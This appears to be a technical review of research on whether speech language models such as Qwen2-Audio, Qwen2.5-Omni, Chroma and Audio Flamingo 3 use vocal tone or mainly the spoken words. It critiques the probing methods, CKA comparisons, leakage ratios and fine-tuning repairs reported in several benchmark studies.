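Koduru and colleagues tested each probe on the one speaker left out of its training. Because Nguyen and colleagues gave each speaker a mostly separate script, the held-out clips contained a new voice and mostly new sentences. This makes the test stricter than most speaker-disjoint evaluations.

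But Expresso has only four actors. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on all 26 of its styles, including those from improvised dialogues, and it correctly labelled 92.47 per cent of read clips from the same four speakers. On EmoV-DB, another acted collection, its accuracy was 27.46 per cent, and it tended to label angry voices "projected". A probe that does well on Expresso may similarly have learned how these actors carry out these instructions. A model answering a question in everyday words has had no chance to learn that.

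### Where the probes find style

The table shows the percentage of clips for which each probe identified the right style, and the last row shows the accuracy of the prompted answers. Guessing would give 14.3 per cent. In Chroma, the layers that Koduru and colleagues probed after the encoder belong to the parts that generate speech.

| Stage | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
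| Best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Projector | 78.5 | 81.3 | – |
| Later layers, start | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Later layers, middle | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Later layers, end | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Prompted answer | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

Whisper's encoder scored 50.0 per cent at the first layer, 83.5 at layer 24 and 81.6 at the last. The small drop from the best encoder layer to the projector in the two Qwen models may therefore have little to do with the projector, which receives the output of the encoder's last layer, not its best one.

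In Qwen2-Audio, probe accuracy stays flat through the language model, so style is still easy to recover from the audio positions even though the model gets nearly every whisper wrong. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy declines slowly, ending at 73.6 per cent. That final figure matters less than it seems to, because the model doesn't use the last layer's output at the audio positions. The answer position gets its information about the audio from the outputs of earlier layers.

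Chroma's results are harder to interpret. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reasoner that takes in speech and writes the text of the reply, a Backbone that converts the Reasoner's output into coarse speech codes, and a small Decoder that adds the acoustic detail. Koduru and colleagues probed the Reasoner's audio encoder, the Backbone and the Decoder, but not the Reasoner's 36 language-model layers, which write the answer. The fall to 57.2 per cent and the recovery to 79.9 per cent both occur along the path that produces the synthetic voice, so they do not show how much information about style the model retains when it writes the text.

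Koduru and colleagues conclude that style collapses when the sound enters Chroma's language model, and that the Backbone later reconstructs some of it from context. But a network cannot reconstruct information absent from its input, so if the Backbone receives style only from the Reasoner, the style must have survived the Reasoner in a form that the probes at the Backbone's entry could not recover. Style could also have entered through the recording of the voice to be cloned, if that recording varied with the clip.

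### Why similar geometry does not mean lost style

Koduru and colleagues left out the 36 layers because of a measure called *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing the hidden states of neural networks. They used it to compare styles within a layer. For whispered and happy speech, for example, row $i$ of a matrix $X$ holds the time-averaged hidden state for a whispered sentence, and row $i$ of $Y$ holds the one for the same speaker's happy reading of it. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

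$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the sentences have the same arrangement in both styles, so that two sentences that are close together when whispered are also close together when happy. A value of 0 means that the two arrangements have nothing in common.

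A high CKA value does not necessarily mean that the model gives the two styles similar representations, although Koduru and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose a layer computed only two numbers per clip. Three sentences in the default style give (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and their whispered versions give (1, 10), (2, 10) and (3, 10). CKA subtracts each set's average, which turns both sets into (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so its value is exactly 1. But a probe could still classify every clip correctly by checking whether the second number is above 5. The subtraction removes any change that a style makes equally to all sentences, which is the easiest kind of change for a linear probe to use.

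CKA also gives disproportionate weight to the directions in which the clips vary most, according to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024). A style signal in a few low-variance directions would barely affect it. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), researchers deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a text model, starting with those that varied least. CKA did not detect a change until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, with chance at 50.

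A low CKA value is also an unreliable sign of separation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which moving a single example in one of two identical sets lowered CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate. A sudden drop doesn't mean that information has been lost, either. In Qwen2-Audio, CKA between styles falls from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the projector, while the probe's results hardly change. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that rotating all the vectors or scaling them equally doesn't change CKA, but other linear maps can, and the projector can stretch some directions more than others.

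CKA between styles is about 0.99 in Whisper's last encoder layer and between 0.03 and 0.06 in Chroma's late encoder layers, yet probes score over 80 per cent in both. Koduru and colleagues note that Whisper's high CKA does not mean that style is absent, but they treat values of 0.98 to 1.0 in Chroma's language model as a complete collapse. Only probes on the skipped layers could establish such a collapse.

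### The question and the list of acceptable answers

The prompt tells the model to reply in English and asks what the person is saying. It then continues: "Describe the tone briefly (e.g. neutral, happy, sad, angry, whispering, confused, laughing)". A keyword list sorts the replies into angry, happy, sad, neutral, whisper, laughing, confused, disgusted, surprised and sleepy, with "other" for replies that match nothing. The accuracies, in per cent, vary enormously by style:

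| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Default | 54.2 | 66.6 | 28.6 |
| Enunciated | 46.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |
| Happy | 13.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| Laughing | 17.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 |
| Sad | 3.8 | 30.4 | 1.7 |
| Whisper | 1.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 |

The list has no category for "enunciated", yet the models score between 37 and 52 per cent on it. Koduru and colleagues must have accepted another category as correct, most likely "neutral", which is also the natural answer for the default style. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would be right for two of the seven styles, or 28.6 per cent of the clips. Koduru and colleagues describe all three models as above chance, but Qwen2-Audio and Chroma would be below this baseline. The probe would also have a harder task than the models, since it has to distinguish enunciated speech from default speech.

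Elsewhere the scoring penalizes the models. The first-match rule counts "cheerful, almost laughing" as happy, so the answer is marked wrong for a laughing clip. "Uncertain", "hesitant" and "questioning" match nothing, although they are reasonable descriptions of someone reading a weather forecast in a confused voice. All three models do very badly on confused speech, but human listeners might also have chosen other words, and Koduru and colleagues did not ask them the same question.

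"Sleepy" is a separate category but never the correct answer, because Expresso's sleepy speech is in its improvised dialogues, not among the seven read styles. Qwen2.5-Omni gave this answer for the sad reading of the forecast, but Koduru and colleagues do not report how often it did so for sad speech overall. Even if the model had called every misjudged sad clip "sleepy", accepting that answer would raise its overall accuracy by only ten percentage points, to about 64 per cent.

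It is possible to put a limit on what any such relabelling could achieve. Koduru and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic, $\chi^2$, which measures how far the answers depart from being unrelated to style. Its value does not depend on what the categories are called. Suppose that a generous scorer translated each category into whichever one style it best predicted. The average squared departure of the style shares from 1/7 within the categories is $\chi^2/(7N)$ when summed over styles, and the shares have to add up to 1. With $N$ clips and seven equally common styles, it follows that

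$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{7} + \sqrt{\frac{6\chi^2}{49N}} .$$

$\chi^2$ is 208 for Qwen2-Audio, 19,519 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 2,343 for Chroma. If $N$ is 10,634, the number of clips that Koduru and colleagues list for a later experiment, the upper limits on accuracy are about 19, 62 and 31 per cent. Qwen2-Audio's reported 19.7 per cent is slightly above its limit, which supports the suspicion that "neutral" counted as correct for two styles.

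Renaming the categories therefore cannot explain the gap in Qwen2-Audio, where the last-layer probe gets 78.7 per cent. Renaming could explain some of the gap in Qwen2.5-Omni, but the best possible translation would still leave the answers about 12 points below the last-layer probe. This limit does not cover distinctions that the keyword list has already discarded. If Qwen2-Audio's replies used "soft" for whispers and "clear" for enunciated speech, the keyword list would put both under "other", and the difference would be visible only in the original replies.

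### The leakage ratio

Koduru and colleagues also wanted to know whether the answers followed the words or the voice. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and normalise it (NMI) to run from 0 to 1. If $\hat t$ is the tone category of the answer, $x$ the sentence and $e$ the style, the *leakage ratio* is

$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)+\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)} .$$

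For Qwen2-Audio this is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056) = 0.977. Chroma's ratio is 0.844 and Qwen2.5-Omni's is 0.272.

Koduru and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio as 97.7 per cent content-driven, but the leakage ratio behind that figure is not a percentage of answers. The ratio is also biased towards 1, because there are only about seven clips for each of the roughly 1,500 sentences. With so few clips, the mix of categories would vary between sentences by chance, so even random answers would seem to depend on the sentence. A model that chose evenly at random among the 11 categories would have a leakage ratio of about 0.99.

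To correct for this, Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven clusters by the words they contained, and used the cluster in place of the sentence. The ratio fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.318 for Chroma and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order is the same, but Chroma's answers now seem to depend more on style than on content. Whether Chroma counts as content-driven or acoustic-driven therefore depends on how finely the text is divided. The corrected ratios probably understate the influence of the words, because a cluster can contain sentences that share most of their words but suggest opposite moods.

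An easier measure to interpret is how often a model's answer stayed the same when only the voice changed. Qwen2-Audio put all seven readings of a sentence in the same tone category for 30.5 per cent of sentences, Chroma for 19.9 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni for 0.6 per cent. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" every time, even for the whisper and the laugh, while Qwen2.5-Omni answered "whispering" for the whisper and "sad" for the sad reading.

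All three models gave unchanging answers for only seven sentences, each containing an explicit emotion word, such as "Happy reading!". Koduru and colleagues think this validates their metric, but a model could have produced the keyword just by repeating the sentence. Recordings whose words deliberately contradict the voice are a better test of how much a model relies on the words.

### Retraining the projector

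If style reaches the language model but does not affect the answer, one possible remedy is to make it more prominent in the language model's input. Koduru and colleagues tried this in Qwen2-Audio by retraining only the projector, which has about 5 million parameters. They attached two temporary linear classifiers to its output, one to predict the style and one to predict which of 20 text clusters the sentence belonged to. The training minimised

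$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(\bar h, e) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}(\mathrm{GRL}(\bar h), c),$$

where $\bar h$ is the averaged projector output, $c$ is the text cluster and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. GRL is a *gradient reversal layer*. It passes the vector on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the correction that comes back during training. The content classifier therefore learns to recognise the cluster, while the projector learns to make the cluster harder to recognise.

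The style classifier reached 93.3 per cent on validation clips. This can't be compared with the earlier 78.5 per cent at the projector, because the training and validation clips were not split by speaker. The content classifier stayed between 14 and 22 per cent, where guessing would give 5 per cent. But the model's prompted accuracy fell from 19.7 to 18.0 per cent overall, from 17.4 to 0.4 per cent on laughing clips, and from 1.2 to 0.1 per cent on whispers. The leakage ratio rose only slightly, from 0.977 to 0.979.

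A linear map can separate style from content even if the two share dimensions in the encoder's output. Koduru and colleagues say that it can't, and that this result was therefore to be expected. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $s + c$ and $s - c$, where $s$ depends only on style and $c$ only on content. Both numbers mix the two signals, but adding them gives $2s$ and subtracting them gives $2c$, and both operations are linear. Separation fails only if style and content change the hidden state along the same directions.

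Their own probes suggest that a linear map could separate most of the style signal from the words. A linear probe with seven outputs depends on at most six directions in the hidden state, because only the differences between its scores matter. A projector that kept only those six directions would not change the probe's accuracy, which is around 80 per cent on unfamiliar speakers and mostly unfamiliar sentences, but it would remove nearly everything that identifies the words. The separation might not be perfect, because the words might still have some influence on the six directions.

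The training more likely failed because it made style easier for a linear classifier to recover at the projector, where recovery was already easy. The new objective rewarded the projector for helping another linear classifier, but not for producing vectors that the unchanged language model could use to name the style. Koduru and colleagues left out the usual language-modelling loss after a preliminary run in which the model stopped producing sensible text. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their encoder on replies that named the style, which made the prompted answers far more accurate. A corresponding experiment would train Qwen2-Audio's projector on correct descriptions of tone. If that failed too, the case for a non-linear projector would be much stronger.

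### Does learning to speak help a model hear tone?

Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its training to generate speech, which they think preserves style information through the language-model layers. This is plausible, since a model that has to speak expressively can use information about tone. But by the last layer, their probes recover style less well from Qwen2.5-Omni than from Qwen2-Audio, whose answers are far worse. If learning to speak helped, it probably changed how the model uses style information rather than how much of it remains at the audio positions.

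The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of speech generation, because the two models differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-Omni has a newer language model, and the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* describes training on 300 billion tokens of audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's developers trained the part that produces speech, the Talker, in separate stages, so it is unclear how much that training affected the part that writes text. On MELD, a collection of emotional lines from television dialogue, the two models score almost the same, 0.570 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.553 for Qwen2-Audio. The words in MELD often reveal the emotion, which may hide a difference in sensitivity to the voice, but the result is still a reason not to generalise from Expresso.

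Chroma is a more serious problem for the explanation. Koduru and colleagues count its language model among those trained only to predict text. But FlashLabs, which developed Chroma, lists the Reasoner, the language model that writes Chroma's answers, as based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. This is a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model that did best, and Chen and colleagues kept the Reasoner's weights fixed while they trained the rest of Chroma. Yet Chroma's accuracy was 22.6 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

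The difference could come from the Reasoner's smaller size or from the instructions and software around it in Chroma. Testing Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on its own with the same clips and prompt would help distinguish these explanations. A score near 54 per cent would suggest that Chroma's setup caused the difference, and a score near 23 per cent would suggest that size did. Testing the effect of speech generation would require training one model twice on the same data, with and without that objective.

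## When the words contradict the voice

When Chroma answered "angry" to all seven readings of "Go to hell!", it was probably relying on the words. If speech language models do this often, it could explain much of the probe-prompt gap, because the hidden states would contain evidence from both the words and the voice while the answer would depend mostly on the words. The leakage ratio measures this with ordinary sentences, most of which only hint at a mood. A harsher test has speakers say something false about their own voices.

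### Two thousand false claims

In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built VoxParadox, a test with 2,000 synthetic clips, 200 for each of ten tasks. GPT-4o wrote scripts that assert a false attribute of the speaker, and speech synthesisers read them in a voice that has the true one. In the age task, for example, an elderly-sounding speaker might say "I am a child". Pang and colleagues chose the voices for age and sex by their listed attributes, and set the pitch contour directly for rising or falling intonation. They kept a clip only if Whisper transcribed it without error.

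Four tasks concern pitch, volume, speed and vocal range. For these, the researchers took a sentence such as "I am speaking at a high pitch", made a lower and a higher version, and joined the three in random order. The model has to name the order. The other tasks are to recognise the speaker's emotion, count the speakers, and find two segments by the same speaker.

Each model gets one score for how often its answers match the voice and another for how often they match the words. Across 12 models, the averages were 15.3 per cent for the voice and 64.3 per cent for the words. GPT-4o Audio had the widest difference, with 8.6 per cent for the voice and 81.6 per cent for the words.

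Guessing would do better than most of these models. If the sample questions that Pang and colleagues published are typical, every task has four options except sex, which has two, so guessing would match the voice 27.5 per cent of the time. In the four ordering tasks, Pang and colleagues count two orders as agreeing with the words, and sometimes both are among the options, so guessing would match the words about 30 per cent of the time. Audio Flamingo 2, an Nvidia model, matched the voice most often, at 30.9 per cent, and matched the words 29.8 per cent of the time. Pang and colleagues suggest that it depends less on the transcript because its encoder learned to match sounds with captions, but guessing would also produce about the same averages.

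People can hear the true attributes much better. On a sample of 200 clips, listeners' answers about the voice were correct 80.9 per cent of the time. They were always right about sex, but were right only 61 per cent of the time about age and emotion, and 56 per cent about intonation.

Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and much of the character of the voice. Audio Flamingo 3's voice score rose from 17.4 to 38.8 per cent, and its agreement with the words fell from 68.5 to 28.9 per cent. They conclude that models can use the sound once the words no longer mislead them, which is true to a limited extent. Ignoring the words and guessing would have produced nearly half of the improvement, and the model's new score was only about 11 points above guessing. Most of the errors on backwards clips must have some cause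 other than misleading words, although reversal may also have spoiled some of the evidence in the voice.

### Probing Audio Flamingo 3

To find out whether the true attributes were in the hidden states, Pang and colleagues probed every second layer of Audio Flamingo 3's encoder and language model. They averaged the states over the audio positions and trained a separate probe for each task and layer. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on 180 clips and testing on the other 20 in each fold.

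In all ten tasks, the probes were much more accurate than the model's answers. The results are plotted as curves without listed values, so the size of each gap is known only roughly. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, the probes did better in the early or middle layers of the encoder than in its last layer, which feeds the projector. In several tasks, probe accuracy dropped further at the projector. For speaker identity, probe accuracy rose through the language-model layers, although the model's answers were right only 23.5 per cent of the time.

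Pang and colleagues infer that, in Audio Flamingo 3, some information about the voice fades before it reaches the language model, and that the language model fails to use much of what remains. In their conference slides, they put the second point more strongly, saying that the information is "present and retrievable, yet the model ignores it".

Pang and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear probes and with deeper ones, and the curves were nearly identical. Qwen2-Audio showed the same pattern as Audio Flamingo 3. Accuracy also declined with depth in HuBERT, a standalone encoder, but stayed level or rose in CLAP, the type of encoder that Audio Flamingo 2 uses. Pang and colleagues attribute the decline to training for transcription. This doesn't easily explain the decline in HuBERT, which learned by predicting masked stretches of unlabelled audio and never had to produce text.

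### A probe that inverts the false claim

The probes might have succeeded without any information about the voice. In the sex task, the speaker's voice is always of the opposite sex to the one the speaker claims to be, so a probe could be right every time by detecting the claimed sex and giving the opposite answer. Similarly, Qwen2-Audio's answers about the speaker's sex were right only 3 per cent of the time, so swapping them would make them right up to 97 per cent of the time.

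The same shortcut would work in at least three other tasks. The emotion clips pair happy with sad and angry with neutral, so the claimed emotion reveals the true one. Intonation is either rising or falling, and the age scripts use only "young" and "old". In the counting task, each speaker has exactly one turn, so a probe could count turns or measure clip length. In the other five tasks, the false claim only rules out some of the options.

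The hidden states contain information about what the words mean. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to classify spoken sentences as positive, negative or neutral in meaning. At layer 21 of Audio Flamingo 3's language model, the probes correctly classified 86 per cent of sentences they had not been trained on. Detecting whether a speaker said "man" or "woman" should be easier.

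Pang and colleagues do not report a control for this. A suitable control would be to train the same classifier on the transcripts alone and compare its performance with the probe's. Comparing linear and deeper probes does not help, because a linear probe can learn the inversion too.

They also don't report how many synthetic voices they used, or whether they tested the probes on new ones. If the age task used only a few voices, the probe could have learned which voices were elderly instead of how age affects speech.

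The results for pitch, volume, speed and vocal range are more convincing. In the study by Chen, Ho and colleagues, the meaning of the words became easier to recover in later layers, so a probe relying on the words should do better there. The probes for these four tasks did worse in later layers, which suggests they were using the sound. The improvement for speaker identity is more ambiguous, because the words could have contributed to it.

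Pang and colleagues repeated the probing on celebrity recordings from VoxCeleb2, with 2,000 examples for each task. These speakers do not systematically misdescribe their voices, so a probe could not succeed by inversion. The gap persisted in many tasks, and some again showed a drop at the projector. This is the best evidence from their probes that Audio Flamingo 3 has information about the voice that its answers do not reflect. But it cannot show how much of the gap on VoxParadox came from inversion, and they do not mention separating the speakers here either.

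### Repairing the model

Pang and colleagues first added the output of two earlier encoder layers, 5 and 15, to the language model's input and trained only the new projectors. The voice score rose from 17.4 to 19.75 per cent, and to 20.8 per cent when they multiplied the layer-5 vectors by ten. This was still worse than guessing, so giving the model more information about the sound was not enough.

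Their main repair, the *prompt-conditioned layer mixer*, chooses among the layers according to the question. A small version of BERT turns the question into a vector, and a small network turns that vector into five weights that add up to 1. The weights apply to encoder layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 and to the last layer. If $H^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $P^{(l)}$ its projector and $\alpha_l$ its weight, the language model receives

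$$\tilde Z = \sum_l \alpha_l\, P^{(l)}\big(H^{(l)}\big).$$

The model can therefore draw more on the early layers for a question about pitch than for one about meaning. The first of two training stages updates only the projectors and the weighting network, and the second also updates the language model. The encoder stays fixed in both. The training data consist of about 1.27 million examples, mostly clips labelled for pitch, speed, age, sex or emotion, and none come from VoxParadox.

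The next step, *direct preference optimisation*, trains only the language model. Each of the 20,000 training examples has a correct option $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ for the same recording and question $x$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

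where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives those of a fixed copy made before this step, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the model favours the correct option more strongly than the copy does. Pang and colleagues describe this step as teaching the model to prefer the voice to the words. But they chose each incorrect option at random, from questions about ordinary recordings, so it usually would not have been an answer that the words suggested.

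To see what the mixer contributes, they also fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 without it. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the voice, with listeners' scores for comparison.

| Task | Listeners | Original | Tuned, no mixer | Tuned + preference, no mixer | Mixer | Mixer + preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 61.1 | 10.0 | 42.0 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Sex | 100 | 16.0 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |
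| Emotion | 60.9 | 24.5 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| Pitch | 87.5 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Volume | 68.8 | 11.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 54.5 | 69.0 |
| Speed | 92.3 | 11.5 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 73.0 |
| Vocal range | 81.8 | 9.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Intonation | 56.2 | 34.0 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| Speaker identity | 66.7 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Speaker count | 96.9 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
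| Average | 80.9 | 17.4 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Agreement with the words fell from 68.5 to 22.6 per cent after both steps. Accuracy also rose from 37.7 to 54.8 per cent on the paralinguistic part of MMSU, a separate benchmark of questions about speech, so the improvement extended beyond false claims.

Fine-tuning alone accounts for 17.4 points of the improvement on VoxParadox, the mixer for another 25.2, and preference training for the last 5.2. The mixer helped most with pitch, which fits the finding that pitch is easier to recover from earlier layers. In Qwen2-Audio, pitch accuracy was 36.5 per cent after fine-tuning without the mixer and 99.5 per cent with it. But the mixer also adds several newly trained projectors, so its advantage may not come entirely from the earlier layers.

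The repaired models provide better evidence about the encoder than the VoxParadox probes do. Their training did not include the false claims, so they could not have learned to invert them, and they had not memorised the benchmark's clips. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on sex rose from 3 to 100 per cent with fine-tuning alone. Because the model received audio only through the encoder's last layer, that layer must have contained enough information to determine the speaker's sex.

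Conclusions about the original language model are harder to draw. Fine-tuning changes what its layers compute, and a million labelled clips can teach it distinctions it did not make before. The original model's later hidden states may never have contained the information that the repaired model extracts from the encoder, or may have contained it in a form that the output step could not use. A failed repair is also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning without the mixer reduced accuracy on intonation from 34 to 7.5 per cent, but the last encoder layer may still contain information about intonation.

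### When the words give no clue to the tone

Chen, Ho and colleagues avoided the inversion problem by varying words and tone independently. They made actors from CREMA-D appear to say sentences from Reddit, using software that can copy a speaker's tone. The resulting collection of 77,559 clips, CREMA-ASIS, combines five tones (happy, sad, angry, disgusted and neutral) with positive, negative and neutral sentences, so an angry voice might be paired with "I appreciate that" or with a complaint. Someone who knew only a sentence's sentiment could do no better on the test set than answer "angry" every time, which would be right for about 25 per cent of clips. The actors and sentences in the test set do not appear in the training data.

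The table shows the percentage of the time that linear probes and prompted answers identified the intended tone, before and after fine-tuning on CREMA-ASIS. The language-model probes read the last layer at the last position in the sequence.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder probe, before | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Language-model probe, before | 52.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
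| Prompted answer, before | 35.6 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Language-model probe, after | 77.0 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
| Prompted answer, after | 78.3 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the language-model probes scored 17 to 28 points higher than the prompted answers, even though the sentiment of the words could not help the probes. In Qwen2-Audio, about half of the difference between the encoder probe and the answers was already present at the last language-model layer. In the other two models, most of it arose between that layer and the answer.

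After fine-tuning, the gap almost disappeared. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio is the clearest case. Its encoder probe scored exactly the same before and after, so the encoder had apparently not changed, yet the prompted answers became almost as accurate as the probe. The tone information Kimi-Audio needed was therefore available from the start, and fine-tuning changed how the later layers used it.

But the probes may be partly detecting peculiarities of the dataset. In a check of 150 clips, the majority verdict of three listeners matched the intended tone in only 64.6 per cent of cases, about ten percentage points below the encoder probes' accuracy. Chen, Ho and colleagues had also removed clips that an automatic emotion recogniser placed in certain wrong categories. For example, they kept a disgusted clip only if the recogniser labelled it "surprised" or "neutral". The recogniser and the probed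 encoders are all based on Whisper, so this filter may have made the tones easier to tell apart in those encoders than they would be in ordinary speech.

Much of what the models learned from fine-tuning seems specific to CREMA-ASIS. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on tone by 43 points there, but by 5.5 points on a set of mostly different recordings and by 1.1 points on emotions in MELD's television dialogue. Audio Flamingo 3 improved by 32.5 points on CREMA-ASIS and by 1.3 and 1.5 points on the other two sets. A probe trained on CREMA-ASIS can also learn patterns specific to that dataset, so the original gap between probe and prompted accuracy probably overstates how much the models knew about tone in general but failed to report.

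The words strongly influenced the prompted answers. Before fine-tuning, the models rarely gave a tone label that conflicted with the sentiment of the words. When a neutral sentence was spoken in an emotional voice, they usually labeled both neutral.

### Neutral words and no words

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares emotional speech in four conditions. The words are neutral, match the emotion in the voice, conflict with it, or are absent, as in a laugh or a sigh. The benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions. The study does not use probes. It compares each model's accuracy with a baseline that accounts for how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives answer $i$ on a fraction $p_i$ of the questions, and $i$ is the correct answer to a fraction $q_i$ of them, the baseline is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. When most clips are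 neutral, a model that nearly always answers "neutral" has high accuracy, but its baseline is about as high.

For recordings with neutral words, the five models that accept audio scored between 16.5 and 34.9 per cent, compared with baselines of 10.7 to 12.8 per cent, so most of them got some information from the voice. Adding a written transcript, which contained no information about emotion, reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9 to 41.7 per cent. Written text may affect a model differently from spoken words. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) reviews evidence that text can suppress intact audio representations in late layers, but cautions that the same mechanism may not operate when the conflict is within one recording.

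The conflicting clips are sarcastic lines from television programmes. From the audio alone, the models scored between 35.8 and 38.5 per cent, slightly below the 39.0 per cent they would have got by always choosing the most common emotion. They mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests they detected the sarcasm but could not identify the emotion behind it. Some models may also have detected the sarcasm from the words.

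For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, accuracy was only 15.7 to 22.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" for most of the emotions. Misleading words cannot explain these errors, because the sounds contained no words. The models may have lacked information about the sounds, or they may default to "neutral" when uncertain. Only probes or option scores could help separate these explanations.

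The condition with matching words is less reliable. Chen, Ho and colleagues found that many of LISTEN's labels for the meaning of the words actually come from the voice. "Somebody please call 911", for example, is labelled "happiness". A text model's judgement of the transcripts' sentiment agreed with LISTEN's labels for only 36.9 per cent of the clips they checked. Chen, Guo and colleagues found a small benefit from matching words and voice, and it may be small partly because some of the clips did not match.

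If models fail because they follow the words, conflict between words and voice should matter most in recordings whose words clearly reveal an emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with GPT-audio on three collections of recordings. When the model received both text and audio, it made more errors when the conflict was greater. This effect was about equally strong in all three collections, even though they differed greatly in how much the words revealed about emotion, so reliance on words seems to be only part of the explanation.

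### Comparison with a transcriber and a text model

Bartelds and colleagues concluded that commercial voice products often behave as if they had only a transcript of the speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested a similar idea by comparing speech language models with *cascades*, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a text model answers from the transcript. To make the comparison fair, Billa built each cascade with the same language model that underlies its speech counterpart.

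The hypothesis applies to tasks in which the sound adds nothing useful once the words are known, such as identifying the topic of a news story. On these, a speech model and its cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two systems agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama, $\kappa$ was 0.93 on news topics. When Ultravox and its cascade were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time.

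On emotion in MELD, where the voice should help, Ultravox's agreement with its cascade fell to 0.52, and Qwen2-Audio's was only 0.30. This lower agreement does not show that the models used the voice well. A cascade with a somewhat newer language model identified the right emotion for 51.8 per cent of the clips from transcripts alone, compared with 39.8 per cent for Ultravox and 43.6 per cent for Qwen2-Audio. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio hardly agreed with its cascade ($\kappa$ = 0.05), but its accuracy of 52.8 per cent was close to guessing.

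When Ultravox and its cascade both misjudged an emotion in MELD, they gave the same wrong answer 68 per cent of the time. Billa compares this with a chance rate of 17 per cent, which assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other six emotions. If both systems default to "neutral", they would often make the same mistake even without interpreting the words in the same way.

Billa also probed the two models for pitch and loudness. Loudness remained easy to recover throughout. A probe explained 63 per cent of the variance in pitch at the first language-model layer of Qwen2-Audio and 48 per cent at the last. In Ultravox, the figure fell from 37 to 31 per cent. Billa concludes that the models retain information about the sound but largely fail to use it.

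To test this, Billa used LEACE to remove the directions in the hidden states from which a linear probe could predict pitch and loudness. Ultravox's accuracy on MELD fell only from 40.8 to 37.7 per cent, as one would expect if it made little use of those directions. Qwen2-Audio's fell from 43.5 to 25.5 per cent. Removing directions that predict the words reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task. But two of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that merely lost information should still have been right about half the time. The models must have stopped giving valid answers. This shows that they need the directions that predict the words to respond properly, but it doesn't show that they ignore the voice.

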